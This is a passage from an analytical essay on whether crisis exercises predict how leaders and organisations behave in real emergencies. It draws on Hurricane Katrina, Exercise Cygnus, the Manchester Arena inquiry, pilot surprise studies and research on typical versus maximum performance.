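Paul 't Hart made a similar argument about what leaders do once a crisis has begun. In *Symbols, Rituals and Power* (1993), he argued that crisis management is partly ritual. A minister who tours a flooded town or announces an inquiry may help restore a sense of order, whatever the practical effect on the flood.

Rituals such as press conferences can matter to people who have lost their homes, but they make leaders harder to judge. A minister who rehearses press conferences will probably give a better one in a real emergency, so the drill would predict how well the minister handles the public part of the job. It might not help predict whether the same minister would disclose an embarrassing failure. A study that scored leaders on how commanding they appeared, both in drills and in real emergencies, could find that drills predict leadership very well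 because both scores would reflect the same talent for performing.

Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, applies Clarke's idea to the reports on lessons learned that officials publish after a crisis. He argues that officials often produce these reports to prove that they have "done something", and that few people consult them afterwards. Because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned from a disaster, a report written for show can pass for a serious one, as a fantasy plan can.

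One of his examples is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina, which called for improvements in planning, evacuation, communications and coordination, among other things. In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) remark that the report surprised nobody in the emergency services, because these problems were familiar to them before the storm.

Some investigations do lead to changes in practice. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland contrasts the Katrina report with the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Investigators traced the danger to foam falling from the fuel tank, and NASA took steps to prevent the damage and began inspecting heat shields much more closely. Birkland thinks such learning is uncommon, but he illustrates the patterns with examples and does not measure how common each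 one is.

Exercise reports, like disaster reports, may not lead to any changes. An organisation can list the same communication failure after three successive exercises without fixing it. Someone assessing the organisation would learn more by asking what it fixed and checking the answer than by reading its reports.

### What planning can do when the plan fails

Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, object to judging plans by how the crisis turns out. They argue that a response can fail despite good planning or succeed despite poor planning, because many other things affect the result and planners can anticipate only some of them. Their argument is theoretical and does not rest on a comparison of plans and outcomes. It applies equally to people who credit a plan with every success and those who blame it for every failure.

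Alyeska promised in its plan to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, in Prince William Sound, within six hours, even in a small spill. For several days no major organisation did so. The plan failed completely there, and the hatchery survived because local fishing communities with no official role in the plan pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out of the bay.

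Good responders sometimes ignore a plan altogether. Eriksson (2010), in *Preparing for Preparedness*, interviewed eight managers about one Swedish municipality's response to Storm Gudrun, which cut off power to 340,000 homes across Sweden in 2005. The municipality did not use its earlier preparedness work, partly because the people who had done it had not passed on what they knew. Instead, staff managed the storm much as they had managed a flood six months before. Supporters of exercises could cite this as some evidence that people repeat what they have recently practised, but these staff had practised in a real flood, and an auditor would not have learned about that experience from the municipality's plans.

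Planning can still be useful when nobody follows the document. *A plan for (certain) failure* (Brown and Eriksson, 2009) argues that planning can make organisations more aware of their own weaknesses and of weaknesses in how they deal with one another. People who have argued over a plan for months may also find it easier to work together in an emergency. Officials who took part in the influenza exercises described earlier valued them partly for building working relationships. This benefit is not automatic. In Alaska, at least five official plans covered the spill, with elaborate arrangements for more than a dozen organisations, but those organisations still spent the critical first days working out who should do what.

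Eriksson and McConnell also value the symbolic purpose of plans more than Clarke does. In their view, a plan that reassures the public has achieved something before any crisis, even if it later proves useless. That may be true, but the reassurance is only worth having if it is justified. Clarke suggests that people who believe in a fantasy document become less vigilant. If so, approving a plan could make an organisation more dangerous, and the likelihood ratio for approval could even fall below 1. Guillén suspects that Clarke is right about this, but notes that Clarke is inconsistent in the book about whether such plans do harm or have no effect.

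In *Controversial issues in crisis management*, Capano and Toth (2024) find that researchers still disagree about whether detailed emergency plans help, how to write them and which events they should cover. Critics complain that some plans rest on optimistic assumptions or that the people responsible lack the capacity to carry them out. Some defenders want plans to be as detailed as possible. Perry and Lindell criticize such documents but consider a written plan an important, though insufficient, part of preparedness.

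This evidence shows that drills have some value, and Clarke does not claim otherwise. He praises nuclear operators who train in simulators and faults the oil industry for planning in far less detail. The Manchester interviewees also described practical changes that staff made because of an exercise.

The view holds up only in a narrower form. A pass carries little information when the assessor rewards a convincing document and cannot find out whether the plan would work. Alyeska's pass would have meant more if the assessor had asked its crew to load the barge and put a boom around a tanker. That test would have shown whether the crew and equipment were ready, though not whether the company's president would believe a telephone call in the middle of the night.

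## The view that exercises find faults but do not forecast leaders' choices

On a third view, exercises are good at exposing faults but poor at nearly everything else a regulator might want from them, including predicting leaders' choices. If a bus has no driver in a rehearsal, it will have none in a hurricane, because the shortage is real. But a mayor who orders an evacuation in an exercise closes no shops and faces no ridicule if the storm turns away, so the decision is a poor guide to what the mayor would do in a real emergency.

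People who hold this view therefore pay more attention to what leaders do after the exercise. Hiring the missing drivers is a small but real decision, because it takes money and staff from other work and means admitting that the city was not ready.

The view holds that the faults found in exercises recur in real crises, and that leaders who fix those faults are more likely to act well when a crisis comes. Three exercises that preceded well-documented disasters support the first claim fairly well and the second much less.

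### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but veered away from New Orleans at the last moment. State planners considered what would have happened if it had hit the city, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan. Money for a full exercise arrived only in 2004. The US Senate's homeland security committee recounts this history in *Hurricane Pam* (2006), a chapter of its report on Katrina.

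Hurricane Pam was an imaginary, slow-moving Category 3 storm that flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 more to be evacuated afterwards. More than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days in July 2004 working out a response. They had so little time that they wrote the plan during the exercise instead of testing an existing one.

The most serious fault they found was in transport. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants judged planning for buses and passengers to be less than 10% complete. The city's emergency planning chief told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. The group planned to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA official at the workshop thought the job would take 5,000 buses a day.

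Katrina struck a month later, on 29 August, and no level of government had arranged the buses. Rescue crews used a method from the Pam workshops. They took people to the nearest dry ground, and other vehicles were supposed to take them from there to medical staging areas. The crews rescued thousands, but many of those people waited there for days without food or water because there was no onward transport.

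The Senate committee still concluded that Pam had improved the response, and would have improved it more if the work had finished earlier. The staging areas provided medical care when the hospitals were full, and FEMA officials used the draft plans before and after the storm. But about a day before landfall, night staff at the federal coordination centre read the plan and found several federal tasks that nobody had dealt with.

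Pam did not cover the most important decision before the storm, which was when the governor and the mayor should order people to leave. State officials had proposed 14 topics, but FEMA thought the proposal too expensive, so the state cut six of them, including evacuation before landfall. Witnesses explained that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, and leaving it out was a defensible choice on a small budget.

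According to the House of Representatives' Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), Governor Blanco and Mayor Nagin had adequate warning 56 hours before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, but they did not make the evacuation of New Orleans mandatory until 19 hours before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could have invoked an annex to the national response plan that told federal agencies to send help without waiting for requests, but he never did. His department argued that the annex applied only to disasters with little or no notice, but the Select Committee rejected that reading.

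Pam shows that a careful rehearsal of a flood can leave out the choices that matter most. It does not prove that exercises cannot test those choices, because organisers could have written both decisions into an exercise.

It is hard to judge leaders by how they followed up on an exercise. FEMA postponed a session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, and the Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, was more willing than most to act. After the Asian tsunami of December 2004, a colleague described him as "obsessed with catastrophic events", and he supported more planning for New Orleans. Judged by follow-up alone, he would have seemed a good choice to take charge, but the Select Committee criticised the Secretary for making him the principal federal official for Katrina when he had not completed the required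 training for that role.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In 2016, Exercise Cygnus rehearsed the UK's response to a severe influenza pandemic. The Department of Health and 12 other government departments took part, along with the NHS, local services, several prisons and staff from the devolved governments, according to the UK government's *Annex A*.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) called the country's command structures a sound basis for responding to pandemic influenza, but judged the country's plans, policies and capability insufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 lessons, which an official briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) sorts into four areas: how central government works with responders, emergency changes to the law, the public's reactions, and the capacity to expand services. One lesson was that every organisation should plan more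 clearly for staff absence.

The exercise also raised doubts about moving hospital patients into social care to free beds. East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) recounts the report's warning that care providers were under significant pressure even in normal times, and that staff sickness combined with widespread infection among vulnerable people could be very challenging. In spring 2020 English hospitals discharged thousands of patients, many of them untested, into care homes.

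By then, officials had acted on part of the report by drafting emergency legislation, which the government used as the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Progress on the other lessons is harder to judge from the government's summary, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has also published. The summary lists the boards, programmes and routine work that dealt with the subject of each lesson, but a board can be responsible for a lesson for years without anyone completing the work. In 2018 and 2019, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal drew staff away from pandemic planning. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, concluded in her first report in July 2024 that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

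The exercise shared that limitation. The UK government states that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic, or to identify what could prevent widespread transmission. It tested how the country would cope once very large numbers of people were ill. In March 2020, ministers had to decide whether and when to close schools and businesses so that fewer people would fall ill. In her second report, in November 2025, Hallett found that the UK's governments had done too little, too late. She cited a modelling estimate, which can be disputed, that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Cygnus does not help predict the delay, because ministers did not have to decide on closures in the exercise.

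The second report also described the culture at the centre of government as toxic and chaotic. Cygnus had found the command structures sound. This was its most reassuring finding and the one closest to leadership, but it was a poor guide to how leaders would behave. The two judgements can both be true, because people can behave badly within a sensible committee structure. Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, had been foreign secretary at the time of Cygnus, and no exercise can forecast the conduct of leaders who have not yet taken office. For the same reason, what one government does about the faults is weak evidence of what the next will do.

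Ministers also had to decide whether to publish the findings. According to Cygnus Reports, a site run by campaigners who wanted the report released, the campaigners made a freedom of information request in April 2020 and applied for judicial review after the department refused. They say the department eventually released the overview report but said it did not have the others they had asked about, including one on population triage. In December 2020 the *Telegraph* published a document showing that the department had received such a report in 2017. If the campaigners' account is right, the way the department handled the exercise afterwards was a better guide to its openness than the exercise itself.

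### Winchester Accord and the Manchester Arena

Before Manchester's hospitals exercised their casualty plan in early 2017, the city's emergency services had also rehearsed a terrorist attack. They held a large exercise, Winchester Accord, at the Trafford Centre shopping complex in May 2016. ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) reports that a police inspector refused to let the fire and ambulance services in, which delayed them by 90 minutes. Triage teams took more than two hours to deploy, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack*. The ambulance service said in its debrief that in a real attack this "would have unequivocally resulted in unnecessary loss of life".

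Much of the trouble involved the force duty officer, the police inspector who takes charge of the first response. The other services were waiting for a call from that officer, who had too much to do. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry into the Arena attack, later called the exercise a significant missed opportunity.

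The police received several more warnings. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that a fire service manager emailed them days after the exercise to suggest a one-day course on what each service could do. The Independent also reported that in July 2016 another exercise, Sherman, simulated an attack in the City Room, the foyer where the bomber struck ten months later. In November the police inspectorate raised concerns with an assistant chief constable, and *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) describes problems that included the force's over-reliance on the force duty officer.

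The same fault recurred on the night of 22 May 2017. Within 26 minutes of the explosion, the force duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, was struggling to manage his different roles and was hard to reach by phone. Fire crews arrived two hours after the attack, and only one paramedic was in the City Room for the first 40 minutes. The report of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) includes evidence from an injured concertgoer who lay on the floor of the railway station for two hours before an ambulance took her to hospital, where she stayed for eight weeks. BBC News (2022) reports that the inquiry found 20 of the 22 people who died could not have survived their injuries, so a faster response might have saved at most two.

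Greater Manchester Police has since admitted that it did not act on lessons from previous exercises that could have reduced the burden on the force duty officer. Some of the fixes were quick and straightforward. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists a shared radio channel for the three services, introduced in May, and a dedicated telephone line to the force duty officer, introduced in June. The services set these up within weeks of the bombing, so they could probably have done so in the year before it.

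Winchester Accord was therefore a very good forecast of what would go wrong. Whether it forecast anyone's choice depends on which account of Sexton's actions is right. He declared Operation Plato, the national response to a marauding terrorist attack, but did not tell the other services. He told the inquiry that he was not overwhelmed and had deliberately kept quiet because he feared they would not send key responders into the City Room. Saunders did not accept that Sexton had coped, and ruled that he "simply had too much to do".

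The exercise showed the cause of the failure a year in advance if Saunders is right, but if Sexton is right, it predicted poor communication for the wrong reason. In the exercise, a police inspector kept the other services away from the casualties, whereas Sexton says he was trying to keep responders with them. An observer at the Trafford Centre would probably not have guessed that the services could also fail to communicate for the opposite reason.

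The exercise was also a poor guide to how the most senior officers would act. The inquiry found that two of them "made no effective contribution to the emergency response", as quoted by BBC News. The problems that witnesses described in the Trafford Centre exercise were at lower levels, in the inspectors' jobs and the links between control rooms.

Commanders also had to work out whether there was a gunman in the building. Andrea Bradbury, a counter-terrorism officer who had retired two months earlier, was in the City Room when the bomb went off. Although injured, she recognised at once that it was a bomb and not a shooting, and she phoned an on-call officer in Lancashire three times to report it. Exercise organisers usually give commanders information through official channels, and are unlikely to include a report that an injured parent phones in to a neighbouring police force.

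The hospitals did better that night, by their own staff's account. They had kept working on the problems their exercises had exposed, while the police had not. This is about as close as the three cases come to comparing organisations that followed up with those that did not. The comparison is loose because the hospitals had exercised more recently, had a more predictable job and did not have to decide whether a building was safe to enter.

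### Why known faults come back

Before the failures in Manchester, the emergency services had a national programme for working together, known as JESIP. Saunders concluded that it had failed, and The Conversation's *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services* notes his view that it had failed before.

In a 2013 review, four years before the bombing, Kevin Pollock examined 32 British emergencies and inquiries since 1986. He found that the same weaknesses in training, communication and leadership kept recurring, and that there was no dependable way of checking whether anyone had acted on earlier reports. A later Emergency Planning College digest covers 24 exercises and incidents since 2005. Rouse and Parker report in *Crisis exercises* that its most common themes were communication and situational awareness (knowing what is going on), which recurred for more than 13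 years.

These reviews may exaggerate how little organisations learn, because a heading as broad as "communication" will cover some problem in almost any large emergency. A fire brigade whose radios fail in 2005 and a council that sends confusing text messages in 2018 have not repeated a mistake in any useful sense. The force duty officer's workload is much better evidence of a failure to learn, because the same fault recurred in the same job in the same police force within about a year.

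Rouse and Parker put much of the blame on exercises that "play safe", with scenarios that the organisation can already handle and that end neatly within eight hours. Their complaint is plausible, though they have some interest in making it, since one works for an oil-spill response company and the other runs a consultancy. It doesn't explain Winchester Accord, an exercise hard enough that the police failed in front of the other services.

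Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest another reason. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option than people who did not.

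If managers treat a lucky escape as a success, they may well do the same with a failed exercise, where no lives were at risk. This is a guess, because the experiments were about space missions and the participants had nothing to lose. A near miss can also work as a warning, as Hurricane Georges did for Louisiana's planners. They began work the following year, but they did not control the budget, and getting the money took nearly five more years. Known faults can therefore persist either because leaders misjudge the danger or because the people who understand it cannot pay for the repair.

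### The selection problem

All three exercises are famous because a disaster followed. If Katrina had turned away as Georges did, few people would know about the Pam workshops. Other cities have surely held exercises that exposed alarming faults and then had no disaster. Nobody holds a public inquiry into those exercises, so a reader of inquiry reports will overestimate how often an exercise's warnings come true.

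Hindsight also makes each warning look more accurate than it was. Pam projected 67,000 deaths, while Katrina, the storm it is remembered for predicting, killed well under 2,000. The toll was lower partly because most residents left beforehand, and the Select Committee judged that the evacuation of the general population had gone relatively well. At least two of the 22 lessons from Cygnus concerned antiviral drugs for influenza, which were of little use against a coronavirus. Someone looking back over 22 lessons will nearly always find a few that fit.

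The problem is worse for the claim that follow-up shows who will lead well. In an invented set of 80 crises, each followed an exercise that found a serious fault. Leaders had ignored the fault in 60 cases and fixed it in 20. The table compares the results if fixing the fault made no difference with the results if it helped a great deal, or at least was associated with better leadership.

| | Bad responses where leaders ignored the fault (of 60) | Bad responses where they fixed it (of 20) | Share of bad responses that followed an ignored warning | Likelihood ratio of having fixed it |
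|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing made no difference | 30 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Fixing went with a better response | 36 | 4 | 90% | 4 |

In both worlds 40 responses go badly, and most of those follow an ignored warning. Anyone who reads only the inquiries into bad responses will conclude that ignoring exercises leads to disaster, even in the first world, where a record of fixing faults does not help predict how leaders respond. Like Clarke's oil spills, the three real cases leave out any leaders who ignored a warning and then responded well.

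Published studies of exercises will not supply the missing evidence. Ledbury and colleagues regard publication bias as the greatest limitation of their review of mass-casualty simulations. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, 19 described live exercises, although a survey of four countries had found tabletop exercises far more common. They also know of exercises that take place every year but never appear in a journal.

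A fair sample would start from a list of exercises drawn up before anyone knew what would follow. Researchers could use the schedule of compulsory exercises in English hospitals. For each exercise, they would record every serious fault, what the leaders spent on it and whether the repair worked when tested. They would then follow all the organisations for years, including those that had no crisis and those that handled one so well that no inquiry took place. They would need to count the faults that never mattered and the faults that wrecked a response although no exercise had found them. They would also need to note when a new leader took over, since the previous leader may have made the repairs.

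To test whether exercises forecast choices, researchers would also need to include exercises that give a hard choice to the people who would have to make it in a real emergency. The UK's national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, Pegasus, could become a useful case if the government publishes what ministers decided at each stage, and when, along with the usual list of lessons. Researchers could then make the comparison missing from Dausey and Moore's account of the influenza exercises, provided that some of the same ministers are still in office when the next pandemic comes.

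## Whether conduct in an announced exercise carries over to a surprise

People at a scheduled exercise know that something is about to go wrong, and they usually have a good idea what. Staff at Exercise Socrates were there to deal with casualties, so they knew which plan to open. On the night of the Arena bombing, commanders first had to work out whether they faced a bomb, a gunman or both.

People who respond well to emergencies may still be bad at recognising them. The operators at Three Mile Island failed to recognise an emergency, and Alyeska's president allegedly made the same kind of mistake. An exercise that opens by telling participants what has happened and which procedure to practise would not reveal either failure.

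How much this matters for prediction depends on whether the same people do well with and without a warning. Researchers can test that directly on airline pilots, who practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers.

### Pilots with and without a warning

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether pilots could apply their training to unexpected events. Several recent crashes had raised this question because the crews had not used skills they had learned in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The researchers put 18 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them stalls, sudden changes of wind near the ground and engine failures on take-off. Some of these events came in the familiar form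 used in training, and others came unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but they reacted more slowly to the unexpected ones and had a lot of trouble applying the procedures they knew.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) points out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised anyone. Landman's team included such a check in their own experiment, which used a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

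Landman and her colleagues recruited 20 male airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. They taught the pilots the recovery procedure recommended by the US aviation regulator and had them practise on eight emergencies, four of them stalls. The pilots repeated the last stall until they got it right, which took most of them two or three attempts.

Each pilot then flew another stall scenario twice. In one run, the researchers told him that he would stall on reaching a landmark after three minutes. In the other, they told him falsely that the session had moved on to illusions of motion. Just before that stall, they asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale placed low in the cockpit, so that he was looking away from his instruments when it began. The order of the two runs varied between pilots.

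The deception worked, since the pilots rated their surprise at an average of 1.4 in the first kind of run and 8.4 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many pilots followed each of four parts of the procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Followed it when warned (of 20) | Followed it when surprised (of 20) | Highest possible likelihood ratio of following it when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
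| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Push the nose down before levelling the wings | 16 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Push down far enough to avoid a further stall warning | 10 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 | 2.8 |

When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots followed less of the procedure, and none followed more. The pilots also took about four seconds to react instead of two, although the distraction probably caused part of that delay.

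Landman and colleagues did not calculate likelihood ratios, but their counts set upper limits on them. Sixteen pilots pushed the nose down first when warned, and six did so when surprised. The warned test would predict best if all six were among the 16. Even then, ten of the 14 pilots who got it wrong when surprised had got it right when warned. Getting it right when warned was therefore at most 1.4 times as common among pilots who got it right when surprised as among those who got it wrong. The true ratio may be lower, and all four upper limits are rough because there were so few pilots.

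The limit on how well performance with a warning could predict performance without one is lowest for the step that most pilots got right when warned. The hypothetical scheduled drill described earlier had the same weakness, since nearly everyone passed it. A failure could still be informative, because in the best case all four pilots who got this step wrong with a warning also got it wrong without one.

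Landman and her colleagues think that surprised pilots have to replace one mental picture of the situation with another before they can find the right procedure. A pilot who expects a stall has done this beforehand, while one who is thinking about motion sickness has to do it as the aircraft drops. Fear is a less likely explanation, because the pilots did not report significantly more anxiety when surprised. Some said that believing a new phase had begun took them out of "performance mode".

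These results do not show that surprise makes pilots dangerous. All 20 recovered, none came close to a critical safety limit, and surprise added less than 200 feet to their average height loss. Many missed parts of the procedure even when warned, so they had not mastered it, and the researchers accept that full training might protect against surprise. The pilots also knew throughout that they were in a simulator. A surprise stall in a real aircraft could affect them more because they would also be in danger.

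Trainers may reduce the problem by making practice less predictable. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that varied and unpredictable training forces pilots to make sense of what is happening, and so understand it better. Her next experiment compared pilots trained this way with pilots who had practised predictable scenarios. The first group coped better with an unexpected situation, but the groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, so an examiner using only those tests would have had little reason to prefer either group.

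### What people can do and what they usually do

A warning gives people time to prepare and a reason to try hard. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988), by Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli, examined the second effect in supermarket cashiers. Till records showed how quickly each cashier scanned items over ordinary shifts, and short timed tests showed how quickly the same cashiers could scan when they knew they were being measured.

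Cashiers' speed in the test and their speed on a normal day had a correlation of only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones. Test speed was therefore a very poor guide to which new cashiers were fastest in everyday work.

Sackett and his co-authors called the first kind of speed typical performance and the second maximum performance. People give a maximum performance when they know that someone is assessing them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. Under those conditions almost everyone tries hard, so the differences between people mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary day people choose how hard to try, so their results also depend on motivation.

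Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) with 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer parts. Eight other volunteers quit, most of them citing boredom. The students tried harder under maximum-performance conditions, where their knowledge and skill predicted their results better and their effort predicted them less well.

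Klehe and Latham (2008) found a similar pattern in a setting closer to management. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, 167 business students rated one another's teamwork in general during their first term and over five days when they were supposed to be at their best. Ability alone predicted teamwork over the five days, while ability and motivation together predicted it over the term.

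Beus and Whitman (2012) combined the available studies in *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* and found a correlation of 0.42, the best overall estimate of how closely the two kinds of performance agree. A test would therefore predict everyday performance about as well as a structured interview predicts job performance.

That figure may be too low. Sackett complained in 2007, as quoted by Klehe and Latham, that hardly anyone had measured the relationship properly. Field studies often compared people's best work on one task with their everyday work on another, or measured the two at different times, and such mismatches tend to weaken a correlation.

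Employers face the same difficulty when they hire. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, note that applicants know they are being watched when they take selection tests, whereas supervisors judge their later work over months. Cascio and Aguinis suggest this is partly why selection tests seldom account for more than a quarter of the differences in job performance.

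Scheduled crisis exercises meet all three conditions for maximum performance. They last a few hours or days, assessors or colleagues are watching, and the participants know they are supposed to do well. A real crisis may also draw out more effort than an ordinary shift at the till, since a chief executive whose refinery is on fire is unlikely to be idle and knows that the public will judge every decision. If people do try their hardest in a crisis, an exercise should predict their performance better than 0.42 suggests.

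This is a good reply about effort, but motivation also includes what people direct their effort towards. An executive can work 20 hours a day to protect the company's share price. Klehe and Latham quote the psychologist Janz: "Maximum performance focuses on competencies, whereas typical performance focuses on choices". A regulator who wants to know whether an executive will disclose a failure is trying to predict a choice.

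Crises also begin on ordinary days, when an engineer's worrying email arrives among 200 others and nobody is assessing how carefully the director reads it. Typical performance is probably the better guide to whether the director notices the warning. It is perhaps also the better guide to how the director behaves in the third month of a crisis, when nobody can still be making a special effort.

Evidence on leadership itself is limited. Klehe and Anderson cite a study of Singaporean military recruits in which openness to new experience was linked to how well the recruits led under maximum-performance conditions, but not to how well they typically led. This suggests that people who lead impressively in a test may not lead well the rest of the time. However, the researchers measured maximum performance in an assessment centre, so the recruits faced a different situation as well as a stronger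 reason to try.

Interviews may be a better guide to everyday behaviour. In earlier work with 79 of the business students, Klehe and Latham found that structured interviews predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork. One kind of interview covered what the students had done in past situations, and the other covered what they would do in future ones. This strengthens the case for asking executives about hard decisions they have already made, provided someone checks the answers.

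### Tests that nobody announces

Organisers can answer much of this criticism by not announcing the test. The simplest no-notice tests conceal only the date. For example, a hospital might ring its surgeons at three in the morning to see who answers. The surgeons soon learn that it is a test, but they have had no chance to prepare for it. Other tests also conceal that they are tests, so participants have to recognise the emergency for themselves.

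New York City has used unannounced drills in its hospitals. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases Using Unannounced Mystery Patient Drills* (Foote et al., 2017) describes 95 drills in 49 emergency departments between December 2015 and May 2016. An actor walked in and described symptoms and recent travel that suggested either measles or Middle East respiratory syndrome, a dangerous viral infection. Staff were supposed to give the patient a mask and move them to a separate room before they could infect anyone else.

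Staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them in 78% of the drills. The typical patient had a mask within a minute and a half of arriving and was in isolation within eight and a half minutes. But the slowest department took 47 minutes to provide a mask, and another patient waited 57 minutes for isolation.

A drill like this is a much better guide to real behaviour than an announced one, because the staff thought they had a real patient. Staff who sent the actor to sit in a crowded waiting room would very likely do the same with a sick traveller who told the same story. The results don't show how much difference the surprise made, since the researchers did not run an announced version in the same departments. They also did not check whether the hospitals that did well went on to catch more real cases. Real patients may also describe their symptoms less clearly than an actor with a script.

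European financial regulators use a longer and more elaborate test. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, specialists first study which criminals or hostile states might attack a particular bank, and how. Hired hackers then spend about three months trying to break into the bank's live systems using the same methods. The bank's security staff do not know about the test, so they have to spot the intrusion among everyday alerts and judge how serious it is. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that regulators select to undergo such tests, normally every three years.

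These tests avoid the worst weakness of a tabletop exercise on a cyberattack, which is that the organiser announces the attack in the first five minutes. They also last long enough to show how security staff typically perform, since staff can't stay on their best behaviour for three months for a test they don't know about. But if their employer is tested this way regularly, some of them may come to suspect that any clever intrusion is the work of the hired team.

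But senior managers know about the test because they have to approve its scope. A small group inside the bank also has to know, so that someone can halt the test before the hackers damage a payment system. If the defenders raise the alarm, it eventually reaches someone who knows about the test and can stop the bank from calling the police or warning its customers. The test can therefore show whether analysts notice an attack and report it, but not whether the chief executive would shut down online banking, because the chief executive may know that the attackers are working for the bank.

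New York's drills have much the same limit, because a receptionist or nurse can handle a possible measles case without asking the hospital's director, and the drill ends before the director has to make a difficult decision.

### From cockpits and emergency departments to boardrooms

These findings from pilots and nurses may not fully extend to executives. The pilots had seconds to act and an agreed procedure to follow, so researchers could count the steps they missed. Executives usually have hours or days, so an extra two seconds makes no difference, and they rarely have a procedure for the decisions that matter most.

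Executives can also consult other people, which ought to protect them from some of the confusion that the pilots experienced. The head of engineering may understand a situation that the chief executive misreads. Consultation helps less when the advisers share the mistake, as with the many British officials who spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic. Landman and her colleagues note that surprise can come without a sudden shock, when an event develops slowly and does not seem threatening at first. Many of the crises that reach a boardroom develop this way, and an organisation can misread one for weeks.

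Surprise, then, probably affects executives most at the beginning, when someone has to notice that the usual assumptions no longer hold. An announced exercise skips that stage, so it will tend to make leaders look more alert than they are. The pilot experiments suggest that this error could be large, but they can't be used to estimate its size. Nobody seems to have tested the same executives on the same crisis with and without a warning.

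Surprise explains much less of how leaders act once they know what they are facing. New Orleans officials had enough notice of Hurricane Katrina to order a mandatory evacuation sooner, so something else delayed the order.

An organisation could test its leaders without notice. The board could agree that at some point in the next two years an engineer would bring the chief executive a false but believable safety warning, among the real ones. The chief executive would consent to the arrangement in general but would not know which warning was false. One or two directors would know, and would step in before any order took effect. They would record whether the chief executive asked questions, whom the chief executive called and how long the decision took.

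Such a test carries some risk. An executive who believed the warning might call a regulator or a major customer before anyone could stop them, and one who felt tricked might trust the engineers less afterwards. An executive might also dismiss a genuine warning as the test, which would be far worse than learning nothing. The organisers could reduce that danger with a firm rule that executives treat every warning as real until someone tells them otherwise.

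A chief executive who can't tell the false warning from a real one has no reason to treat it differently, even if they know a test is due. So their response should be a fair guide to what they would do in the first few hours of a real emergency. It would be a weaker guide to what they would do in the weeks that follow, because the organisers have to reveal the test before the plant has lost a day's production.

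## Whether real costs change what leaders decide

Surprise doesn't explain why the mayor of New Orleans ordered the Katrina evacuation so late, but the cost of giving the order might.

Doubts about whether exercises predict leaders' choices often rest on the lack of real consequences. In an exercise, a chief executive can halt production or admit a fault and lose nothing. In a real crisis, the same decision may cost the company millions and get the executive fired or sued. If those consequences are what make the decision hard, the exercise removes the difficulty and almost anyone can pass it.

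Leaders have almost nothing to lose in an exercise. They may worry about looking foolish in front of colleagues or the board, but that usually pushes them towards the textbook answer. It is less obvious that the prospect of real losses changes what leaders decide, or that it makes exercises poor predictors. If it made every leader equally more reluctant to stop production, the exercise would overstate how well they would all do but still rank them correctly. The exercise would fail as a forecast only if the prospect of real losses affected some leaders much more than others, or if nearly everyone gave the right answer when they had nothing to lose.

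### Imagined and real choices

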